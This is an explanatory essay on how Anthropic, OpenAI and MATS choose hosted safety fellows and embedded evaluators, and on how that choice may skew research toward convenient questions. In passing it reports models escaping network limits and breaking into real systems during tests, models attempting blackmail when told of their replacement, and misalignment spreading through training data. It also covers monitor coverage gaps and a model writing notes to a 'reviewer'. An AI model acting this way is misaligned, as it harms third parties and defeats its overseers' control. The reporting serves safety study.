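# How AI developers choose the outside researchers they host, and what those researchers study

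## Where a developer decides who comes in and what is studied

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their own safety researchers study how a model could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Several developers also host outside researchers for a limited time, providing them with access, mentors, money or computing power. Outside researchers come for things they cannot get elsewhere, which gives the host most of the say over who comes and what they study.

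### What a place inside offers

Some safety research needs little more than an ordinary account, which lets an outsider put questions to a finished model and read its answers. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 policy paper, researchers can design safety tests remotely but need a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to study its inner workings. Outsiders rarely get the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes testers who mostly send queries and read outputs, learn little about how the developer built the model, and have days rather than weeks for the job.

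There is also more to study than the public model. Developers use their newest models internally before release to write code and run experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI models bypassed the limits on their internet access during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. To study those procedures, researchers need internal records and access to the people who can explain them.

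The host also benefits, because outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a system, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It also describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies.

Hosting takes a few forms. A fellow joins the host's staff for a fixed term, usually to work on one project with a mentor, and a residency is much the same. A secondee works at the host but keeps a job elsewhere, such as at a university or a government institute. An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation and assesses the host itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines this last form as one in which independent evaluators see internal systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, typically while working in the developer's offices. The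 form affects how much a researcher has to lose. A fellow may depend on the host for a salary and a reference, a secondee has a post to return to, and an evaluator's employer may want to be let in again.

### Five decisions and one invented project

Five decisions shape what a hosted researcher does: who may apply, whom the host admits, which question the researcher takes up, what access the researcher gets to study it, and whether the arrangement continues after the term ends. Programmes differ in who makes each decision.

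Suppose a researcher who teaches computer science wants to know how often a developer's monitoring misses misbehaviour by its own AI agents, the systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code. The monitoring software, often a second AI model, reads the record of what the agents do and flags anything suspicious for a person to look at. Charnock and colleagues recommend this subject as one of the first for embedded evaluators. They divide it into coverage (whether the monitors see the activity that matters), detection (whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour) and follow-up (whether anyone escalates and reviews the flags). The researcher plans to test all three, mainly by staging 500 harmful actions and counting how many are flagged to a person.

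The conditions for applying could end a project before it starts. A developer might invite proposals for better tools for overseeing agents, and a researcher who wants to show what the present tools miss may conclude that her project doesn't fit. The developer might also require six months of full-time work on site, which few people with teaching duties can do. Some conditions have legal origins. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* forbid subcontractors to source personnel from comprehensively sanctioned territories. These measures don't cover visiting researchers, but under a similar rule for research, a researcher would lose a co-author who lives in such a territory. Other conditions are too vague for an applicant to show that she meets them. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) noted that OpenAI's safety framework at the time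 mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted.

A host with twenty places and several hundred applicants has to turn away good people, and its staff may well rank highest the projects that fit their own current work. Suppose a qualified applicant's project ranks thirtieth. Unless the host gives reasons, neither she nor anyone outside can tell whether it was rejected for its subject or for weak statistics. The same worry applies to evaluators. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reports that experts are concerned about evaluators' independence when Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews.

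She might instead get in, and her mentor, who is building a better monitor, might propose that she collect examples to train it on. This is useful work and more likely to succeed within the term, but it abandons her original question. A milder change would keep the test but confine it to records that the monitor already reads. She could then study how well the monitor detects problems in those records, but not whether it misses other records, which can be the part that matters. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that its work on containment and monitoring had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A study confined to well-monitored records could have given a monitor a perfect score without revealing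 a gap like that. Still, it would be hard to fault the mentor. According to *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, there is some agreement on which directions in safety research are promising but little on their relative importance, so a host can defend almost any choice among sensible projects.

Limited access can narrow a project even when its stated question stays the same. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on external access, separate what a tester may do with the model, what the tester learns about it, and how long the tester has. Our researcher needs to plant staged actions in live traffic and read what reviewers did with the flags. If she may only send examples to the monitor, she can measure detection only on those examples. If the host picks the logs, her results cover only the logs it picked. Time can also be short. Two outside testers, Apollo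 Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose she has time for only 20 staged actions and the monitor catches every one. That result would be correct but would reassure people more than it should, because the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 500 actions and no misses, the upper limit would be about 0.6 per cent.

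*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls this situation "independence by permissions": academics do good independent research, but the developer determines its direction by choosing what access to grant. The paper adds that researchers may not know which permissions to request. A researcher cannot ask for the records of an internal tool she has never heard of. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that by default it gives outside assessors models intended to be public or production-ready, with deeper access "when the evaluations necessitate it". Deeper access therefore depends largely on who judges whether it is necessary. Charnock and colleagues would instead have the developer give embedded evaluators whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and tell them that reason.

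The host decides whether to invite a researcher back when her term ends. Suppose the monitor missed 30 per cent of the staged actions and the host has since repaired it. Only a second round of tests could show whether the repair works, so if the host does not invite her back, readers have to rely on its word. A developer's internal systems also change so quickly that any single result goes out of date, which is why Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously. Hoping for a second term, or a job, may lead a researcher to propose a gentler study in the first. Renewal does not help much if the work has no influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" where evaluators lack access or resources, or where their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

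Nobody has forbidden anything in any of these versions, and each step has an innocent explanation that may well be the true one.

### Inconvenient questions and agenda skew

The monitoring test is an inconvenient question, meaning a research question for which one plausible answer would lose the host money, damage its reputation, expose it to legal risk or limit its freedom to release a model. The test is inconvenient even if the monitor turns out to catch everything, because a bad result was plausible when the researcher proposed it. She need not be hostile and only wants to measure how much the monitor catches, whereas an adversarial project sets out to show that a model, safeguard or claim fails. Hosts often welcome adversarial projects, since they would rather hear of a flaw in a safeguard from a colleague than from a criminal.

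Agenda skew occurs when a smaller share of hosted research addresses inconvenient questions than if qualified people did the research without the host choosing who comes in or what is studied. In a hypothetical example, if 40% of the studies would address inconvenient questions without the host's choices, but only 15% of hosted studies do, the skew is 25 percentage points.

This is different from bias in a study's results, such as a report that the monitor catches 95 per cent of staged actions when the data show 70. Peer review and replication help to correct that kind of bias, and developers have adopted some measures of their own. OpenAI states that no payment to an outside assessor depends on the results. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes how assessors can re-run a developer's tests to check the results. These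 measures only help with studies that were carried out. A reader who checks all 100 hosted papers and finds every one honest still has a lopsided picture if the 25 missing ones would have brought worse news.

Agenda skew is hard to establish because it requires a comparison with research that did not happen, although it can be modelled and to some extent measured. A host with a skewed agenda may still add to the total amount of inconvenient research, since the monitoring study, for example, could not take place without a host. A low share of such research in one company's programme does not necessarily mean that anyone at the company avoided the subject, because applicants may have avoided it themselves.

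### Why hosts want control

Developers have serious reasons for keeping control of these decisions, and incidents in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case on security. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities, and they reached the internet through a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment. Days later OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two of its testing partners. In one, at the security firm Irregular, the fictional target of an exercise happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. A host that gives such a model to a careless visitor therefore puts strangers' computers at risk as well as its own. The model's weights could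 also be stolen, and Anthropic has been reducing the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold them.

All this justifies vetting people and setting strict conditions for dangerous tools, but it is a weaker reason to restrict which questions they study. Our researcher could stage her harmful actions in a sealed copy of the system, under supervision, and still report how many the monitor missed. The incidents also took place in outside testers' environments, and Charnock and colleagues list stronger physical security as one advantage of having evaluators on site.

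Trade secrets are harder to protect. Even limited technical access can reveal a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues explain in their paper on external access, and people who review several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear embedded evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, and that the measures under discussion include having employees observe them at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. But to judge a model's risk, an assessor may need some of what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property. For example, a monitor's rules are valuable to competitors and to anyone who wants to evade the monitor, but our researcher can hardly explain its failures without them.

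The law also limits hosts. Agents' logs may contain customers' data, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the privacy of data subjects and legal uncertainty among the usual reasons for restricting outside access. A host may also face liability for what a visitor finds. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may worry about assessments exposing improprieties, and suggest agreed procedures for publication and for disclosures required by law. A company lawyer may raise both the need to protect other people's privacy and the company's own interest in avoiding exposure.

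The most obvious constraint is mentors' time. A staff member has to explain the systems, arrange permissions and check what information leaves the company, and the people who can do this are usually the ones most needed elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and moved researchers from model training to safeguards and security. A company with staff in such demand can host only a few outsiders, and a mentor will do a better job on a project close to their own.

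Computing power is similarly scarce. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous malicious users could make its open model gpt-oss, the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise not commonly available outside the major labs. So it asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments, and it changed the final procedure after their comments. This was probably the best use of the outsiders, but it meant they were checking OpenAI's answer to a question OpenAI had chosen.

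Hosts also know their own systems better than outsiders do. Apollo Research, itself an outside evaluator, concedes that developers have far more context on their training runs than third parties can feasibly build up. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing that it wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. An outsider drafting a proposal a month earlier could not have known to ask about that. A host that steers a newcomer towards such a problem may save her from spending half a year on a question its staff have already settled. But hosts also know which problems would embarrass them, and *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* cautions that a company's incentives may not favour responsible decisions about access. Hosts' knowledge is a good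 reason to let them suggest questions and comment on proposals, but a weaker reason to give them the final decision.

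## Two fellowships: Anthropic's and OpenAI's

In the Anthropic Fellows Program, the company's researchers suggest questions and the fellows choose among them. OpenAI began a similar fellowship in September 2026, though much less is publicly known about it. Both companies describe their programmes partly as a way to train new safety researchers. This aim is relevant when judging how they pick questions, because newcomers to a field often do better with a question from someone who knows it.

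### Anthropic: from application to paper

Anthropic launched its programme in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic planned for them to work with its researchers for six months without becoming employees, and hoped each would finish with a paper as first or joint first author. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and the term is now four months.

For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic wanted people who could program fluently in Python and work full time for four months. Applicants also needed to already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, because the company could not sponsor visas for fellows. It did not ask for a doctorate, publications or earlier work in machine learning. The computer science teacher who wants to test a developer's monitoring would have the skills but would need leave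 from her university.

Selection began with a written application and reference check, followed by technical tests and interviews, and ended with a discussion of research. Constellation, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research, managed the applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley workspace that fellows use. Anthropic calls Constellation its recruiting partner, which is a lesser role than that of a selection panel, a group outside the host's control that decides whom to admit. Anthropic does not state who makes the final decision on an application. Its postings also omit the number of applicants, so outsiders can't calculate an acceptance rate.

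Successful applicants then look for a project and a mentor. Mentors "pitch" their ideas, as Anthropic puts it, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it in close collaboration with the mentor. The work has to be empirical and fit the company's overall research priorities. Anthropic's posting for the mid-2026 cohorts named 15 potential mentors and had them "lead" projects in five areas:

- scalable oversight, which means keeping models helpful and honest even when they outperform the people checking them;
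- adversarial robustness and control, or keeping models safe when someone attacks them or when they work against their operators;
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it;
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model;
- AI welfare, which deals with whether AI systems might have interests of their own that deserve protection.

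"Lead" suggests less freedom for the fellow than "pitch" does, and in practice the freedom probably depends on the mentor.

If 15 mentors each pitched two projects, a fellow could choose from 30, but she could not study a subject that nobody had pitched unless a mentor let her change a project substantially. Suppose all 15 mentors think somebody should study how Anthropic decides to release its models, but each thinks it is someone else's job. The subject would then be missing from all 30 pitches, even though nobody decided to exclude it.

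Once the project starts, fellows mostly use open-source models and public APIs, which let any customer's software send requests to a model. Anthropic paid $3,850 a week in that round and added about $15,000 a month for computing, so a fellow cost the company roughly $125,000 over four months, not counting the mentor's time. That is enough for serious experiments on public models, but our researcher would still lack the internal records she needs, which embedded evaluators are more likely to see. Anthropic writes that fellows "primarily" use external infrastructure, which leaves room for exceptions, but it does not say how a fellow would get one.

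*This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that the programme also expanded during 2026, from focusing only on safety to offering five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and a track for economics, society and policy. *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, lists the economics and policy track as Anthropic Institute Fellows, starting in January 2027. Anthropic offers $4,615 a week for that track, about 20 per cent more than the earlier rate. The track has a workspace in San Francisco and its own application form.

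These changes could raise or lower the share of inconvenient questions. Work on machine learning systems is largely about making models run faster and more cheaply, and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) can make models more capable as well as better behaved. More places in those two streams would lower the share across the whole programme, even if the safety fellows' work stayed the same. The economics track might raise it, because an economist could ask whether Anthropic's products are putting young people out of work, and a yes would be unwelcome.

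### What the success figures count

Anthropic has published several figures for how its fellows fare, and they describe different groups.

| Figure | What it counts | Fellows covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | Produced a paper | First cohort | Anthropic, earlier text |
| Over 40% | Joined Anthropic full time | First cohort | Anthropic, earlier text |
| Over 40% | Received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts" | Anthropic, mid-2026 cohorts |
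| 25–50% | Received a full-time offer | Previous cohorts | Rumage, June 2026 |
| Over 65% | Published work from the fellowship | All fellows since early 2025 | Anthropic, current text |
| Over 35% | Joined Anthropic full time | Past cohorts | Anthropic, current text |

Anthropic is the only source for its rows, and no outsider appears to have checked them. The first cohort was also small. If it had the planned 10 to 15 members, "over 80 per cent" means between 9 and 13 people with papers, and "over 40 per cent" means between 5 and 7 new employees. Anthropic applied the 80 per cent figure to its "previous cohorts" in its mid-2026 posting, but applies it to "one of our earlier cohorts" in its latest text for the economics track, which is more careful.

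The drop from 80 to 65 per cent does not necessarily mean that later fellows did worse. A fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, and some of the 200 had probably only just finished or were still at work. Anthropic gives no breakdown of the fellows who have not published. Most research programmes have projects that fail or run late, so the gap is unremarkable in itself. It would be relevant to agenda skew only if inconvenient projects went unpublished more often than others, and nobody outside the company can tell whether they did.

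### OpenAI's pilot

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Its priority areas include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents and "high-severity misuse domains". OpenAI prefers work that is empirically grounded, technically strong and relevant to the wider research community. It ranks research ability, technical judgment and execution above credentials, and it welcomes social scientists and privacy researchers as well as computer scientists. It expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

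OpenAI's terms closely resemble Anthropic's. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports the same $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows can work at Constellation in Berkeley or remotely. OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about access. It gives fellows credits for its public API and other resources "as appropriate", but no access to internal systems. Our researcher could therefore study how well a monitor works on agents she builds from public models, but could not measure OpenAI's own monitoring from the inside.

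OpenAI asks applicants for reference contacts, although Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reported that they would need letters. The difference is small, but asking for contacts saves referees time, because OpenAI can call only the referees of applicants it is seriously considering instead of requiring a letter for everyone.

OpenAI has said little about who decides. It promised to review all submissions itself, and it directs applicants' questions to an address at Constellation. Exame reports that candidates pass technical tests and interviews with mentors before getting a place. A repost of the application details on Scholars World, a scholarship-listing site, gives the same order: a review of the application and references, technical assessments and interviews, then a live interview with one or more potential mentors. If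 that is right, a mentor who sees no use for a project can probably stop it, so a project has to appeal to an OpenAI employee before it can start. This is hard to avoid in a programme built on mentoring.

It is also unclear whether applicants bring their own research question. OpenAI describes the pilot as support for "independent" research, which suggests that they might, but its announcement does not mention a research proposal. According to Exame, the form includes questions about applicants' careers and personal ambitions, among other things. As of early October 2026, three weeks into the programme, OpenAI had apparently not published the fellows' names or a list of their projects.

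The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that OpenAI announced the program hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI had promised the superalignment team a fifth of its computing power over four years but closed it in May 2024. It closed the AGI-readiness team that October. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, commonly means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The Next Web adds that the fellowship keeps outside researchers at a distance from the company and does not restore its internal safety work.

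The timing is weak evidence of why OpenAI created the fellowship, since a company can hardly recruit mentors, arrange a workspace and set a five-month calendar in a few hours. The criticism about distance is stronger. An employee on a safety team may be able to ask repeatedly for internal records, and a fellow who works only through the public API cannot take over that part of the job. But OpenAI still has researchers who work on monitoring and oversight, and fellows can be a good addition to that group even if they could never replace a safety team.

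### MATS, where a nonprofit runs the programme

MATS, a nonprofit that trains researchers in AI alignment, security and governance, is a useful comparison because neither company runs it. Many of its mentors do work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while others come from independent groups such as Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project. Its ten-week autumn 2026 programme gives fellows $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, along with housing, meals and travel.

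Applicants to MATS, a nonprofit, name the tracks and "streams" they want to join. A stream is one mentor or a group of mentors with their fellows. MATS controls the programme but lets each stream set its own research agenda, so mentors have most of the say over research questions. *OpenAI Safety Team*, MATS's description of one stream, says that most fellows will work on something that fits into a mentor's ongoing research, and that concrete overlap with one or two mentors' interests matters more than a broad interest in safety. *Tomek Korbak, Micah Carroll*, MATS's description of a smaller stream under two OpenAI researchers, gives only one rule for choosing a project, which is that a mentor will talk through ideas with the fellow. Neither description says whether MATS or the mentor makes the final choice of fellows.

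The OpenAI stream at MATS is also the best available clue to what OpenAI's own fellows work on. Scholars World lists 16 potential mentors for the fellowship, nine of whom also appear in the MATS stream, and presumably their interests are much the same in both programmes. Their example projects at MATS include finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) that work against many defences, testing whether people can get round OpenAI-style checks on abusive accounts, and running monitoring studies that build tests from production data (records from real use). More conceptual projects deal with the concentration of power.

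Several of these questions are inconvenient, and the one about production data is close to our researcher's project. At least some OpenAI staff therefore want outsiders to look for failures in safeguards. But a fellow who joined them would still work on a mentor's line of research, with whatever data the mentor could arrange. The larger advantage of MATS is that an applicant whom one stream rejects can try another. A mentor at Redwood Research has no OpenAI product to defend and might take a question that every OpenAI mentor had passed over, but the fellow would then have to work without OpenAI's data.

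Constellation, in Berkeley, has a similar mix of company and independent researchers. Its list of mentors for research fellows includes people from Redwood Research and the research group Truthful AI, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who take part through their companies' own fellowships.

### What the fellows have studied

Only Anthropic's programme has past projects to examine. Anthropic describes five on the programme's page, and they differ in how unwelcome their results could have been to the company.

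The best known is a study of agentic misalignment, or harmful behaviour that a model chooses while pursuing a task. Fellows put 16 leading models from several companies into simulated offices, where the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. They gave each model a reason to act badly, such as a plan to replace it or a conflict between its goal and the company's. Models from across the industry acted harmfully, including by attempting blackmail. The question was inconvenient for Anthropic, which sells such a model and whose reputation centres on safety.

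Another group discovered what they call subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers had rigorously filtered the data. The effect occurred only when teacher and student came from the same base model. That limits the danger but does not help developers much, since a company that trains new models on the output of its existing ones may well use the same base for both. The finding casts doubt on this cheap and convenient way of making training data.

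In a third project, fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, along with two previously unknown flaws. Anthropic concludes that profitable hacking without human help is now technically feasible. This result is inconvenient too, because it can strengthen the case for restricting a model. The two remaining projects are tools. One blocks whole classes of jailbreaks based on only a handful of examples, and it became a key part of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, the protections the company requires for more dangerous models. The other, which anyone can use, traces some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

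By this count, three of the five projects took up an inconvenient question, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic steers its fellows away from bad news about models. But a study can embarrass a company's model and still serve the company. Anthropic argues in public that advanced AI is dangerous and needs rules, and vivid evidence of danger helps it make that argument. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The blackmail result also covered Anthropic's competitors, so it did not single Anthropic out. These benefits to Anthropic don't make the result less true.

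Research on the company's own conduct is less likely to have that double effect. A fellow might ask whether Anthropic kept the promises in its safety policy, whether it released a model before finishing its tests, or whether commercial pressure changed a safety decision. None of the five projects, and none of the research areas that Anthropic lists for its safety fellows, covers such questions. The recent entries on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which carries fellows' projects, are also technical. One describes a method for uncovering misalignment that a model picked up during fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose). OpenAI's fellowship has no projects to sort yet, and its priority areas don't mention the company's conduct either, although "ethics" and "among others" could include it.

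This absence is weak evidence of skew. More than 130 fellows have published work, and the five projects the company picked for a recruitment page are a poor sample of it. Even if one project in ten dealt with Anthropic's conduct, five chosen at random would include none of those 59 per cent of the time. The company also had a reason not to choose at random, since a recruitment page features work that attracts programmers. Someone would have to classify all the fellows' work to get a usable figure.

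The programme's design explains some of the rest. Anthropic selects for programming and experimental skill, so its safety fellows mostly prefer testing models to auditing companies. Fellows also do not see the internal emails and meetings that would show whether a safety decision gave way to commercial pressure. Researchers who want to investigate Anthropic's conduct may prefer not to be paid by it.

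Lack of access does not explain the whole gap, however. A fellow could compare the tests that Anthropic has promised in its published safety policies with the tests it reports for each new model. The project would need only public documents, and four months should be enough. It would also plainly be inconvenient for Anthropic, so it would be a good test of whether mentors avoid such subjects. If Anthropic published every pitch for each cohort, including those that no fellow took up, outsiders could see whether any mentor had offered such a project. If one had and the fellows turned it down, the gap would reflect the fellows' tastes more than the company's.

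### The prospect of a job

Many fellows hope to be hired, and Anthropic encourages this. It says a good candidate "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". It doesn't guarantee offers but tells fellows that strong performance may show that they would fit in. OpenAI doesn't mention jobs in its announcement, and according to the application details on Scholars World, it asks only that candidates be excited to move into full-time safety research.

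The incentive could influence a fellow's choice of project without any pressure from the company. Suppose she values a job at the host at $200,000 more than her next best option, and guesses that choosing the more awkward of two projects for the company would cut her chance of an offer from 40 to 30 per cent. That project then costs her $20,000 in expectation, or about five weeks' stipend. Her guess may be wrong, and her mentor might admire the bolder choice. But she has to decide in the first weeks, when she hardly knows the mentor, and the safe project looks less likely to lose her the job.

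The high rate of hiring has a good innocent explanation. An employer learns far more about a fellow from four months of shared work than from a day of interviews, and the fellow learns what the job is like. The programme also attracts people who already want to work at Anthropic, so many of them would accept an offer whatever they had studied. A trainee scheme with no skew in its research agenda could therefore easily hire a third of its trainees. Anthropic says it has supported many more fellows in finding full-time safety work elsewhere.

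Skew depends on whether fellows with inconvenient projects get fewer job offers than other fellows. Anthropic has the records to check this but has not published offers by type of project. Even with its numbers, the check would be rough. If 50 of 200 fellows had inconvenient projects and 25 per cent of them received offers, compared with 40 per cent of the other 150, the difference would be only just distinguishable from chance. The check would also miss fellows who dropped an inconvenient idea in their first week because they wanted the job.

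## METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's fellows mostly work with models and tools that anyone can use, but since October 2026, six people from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) have had a view of the company much closer to an employee's. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and reviews what developers say about the risks. It appears to have wide freedom over what it studies at Anthropic, but Anthropic decided to let it in and decides how much it can see.

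### From the pledge to the placement

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. According to Reuters, he wants them to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

On September 18 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to attack models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic had therefore chosen an evaluator before settling the evaluator's rights, which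 left Anthropic in a strong position to bargain over them.

Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. One of the four safety measures in the one-page document is independent evaluation, for which the companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and, according to Reuters, did not specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore keep this pledge while choosing its own evaluator and setting the terms of the review.

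Two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, which was less generous than the public promises. By October 8 Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic would have negotiated differently with evaluators it had long worked with than with new ones.

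METR published its own proposals on October 14, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced the placement the next day. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

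These terms are far better than METR's early ones. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had done that work under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies and no formal expectation that they would inform release decisions.

### Three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators.

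| Tier | Access | Publication | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object in public | Nobody named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

CNA reports that every partnership except METR's is at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights, though it does not place Faculty in a tier.

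SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which sets out how dangerous the company believes its models are. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, objects that the assessment relies largely on subjective evidence and asks for a third party to check the key claims against the company's non-public data.

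Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, particularly on biological weapons, where a careless sentence could help someone make one. But it also means SecureBio is writing about a company that will soon decide whether to give it more access and stronger rights. This may not influence SecureBio at all. Anthropic could remove the doubt by publishing its criteria for moving an evaluator up a tier, and basing them on things like secure data handling, not on what the evaluator concludes.

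### Who decides what

Anthropic chose all three evaluators, assigns the tiers, and decides who meets its selection criteria. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out good criteria, including expertise in assessing frontier models and independence from the company. An evaluator should hold no equity in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

Reuters describes the six as METR employees but does not report whether Anthropic had a say in choosing them. Presumably METR proposed them and Anthropic at least ran security checks. METR also works with OpenAI, so the proposed ban on working at two labs at once would make it divide its most experienced people between the companies. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team is walled off from its METR colleagues, so the six cannot simply show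 a puzzling result to a specialist at METR.

METR seems to choose its own questions inside Anthropic. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had previously worked with control their own methods and criteria, and METR is the clearest example. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR as saying that its report will cover "scope, access, and other limitations."

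METR has no access to customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Each exclusion has an ordinary justification, but each also rules out some research. Without customers' data, METR cannot check for itself how often Anthropic's safeguards miss misuse in real conversations. The exclusion of privileged information could matter most for research on the company's conduct. If managers ask a lawyer whether releasing a model would break a safety commitment, that exchange is probably privileged, so METR can read less about such decisions the more often managers consult lawyers. Anthropic also has reason to be careful with what it does share. According to METR's *Updates* page, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

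The arrangement is voluntary, and the Reuters reports mention no fixed term or notice period, so either side can presumably end it. If METR left, it would lose its access but could explain publicly why, which would embarrass Anthropic so soon after it advertised the partnership.

METR's staff have more freedom inside Anthropic than a fellow does. They can examine how Anthropic handled an incident without a mentor having proposed the idea. But a host can influence the agenda through its choice of evaluator, without refusing any question. By choosing METR, Anthropic has already made some subjects more likely to come up than others. METR specialises in what AI systems can do on their own, how well developers monitor them and what goes wrong in incidents. A team of labour economists or consumer lawyers with the same access and freedom would ask about other things, such as lost jobs or misleading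 advertising.

### An evaluator the company can live with

Critics worry that a company will choose evaluators it finds comfortable. Suppose that, of five competent and honest organisations, four would call a risk report's argument adequate and the fifth would call it weak. A company that knows their habits could hire one of the four and receive a sincere, favourable review, and the public would never learn what the fifth would have written. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies' power over access also gives them leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

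In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research, and found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and an internal survey on the use of its models. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

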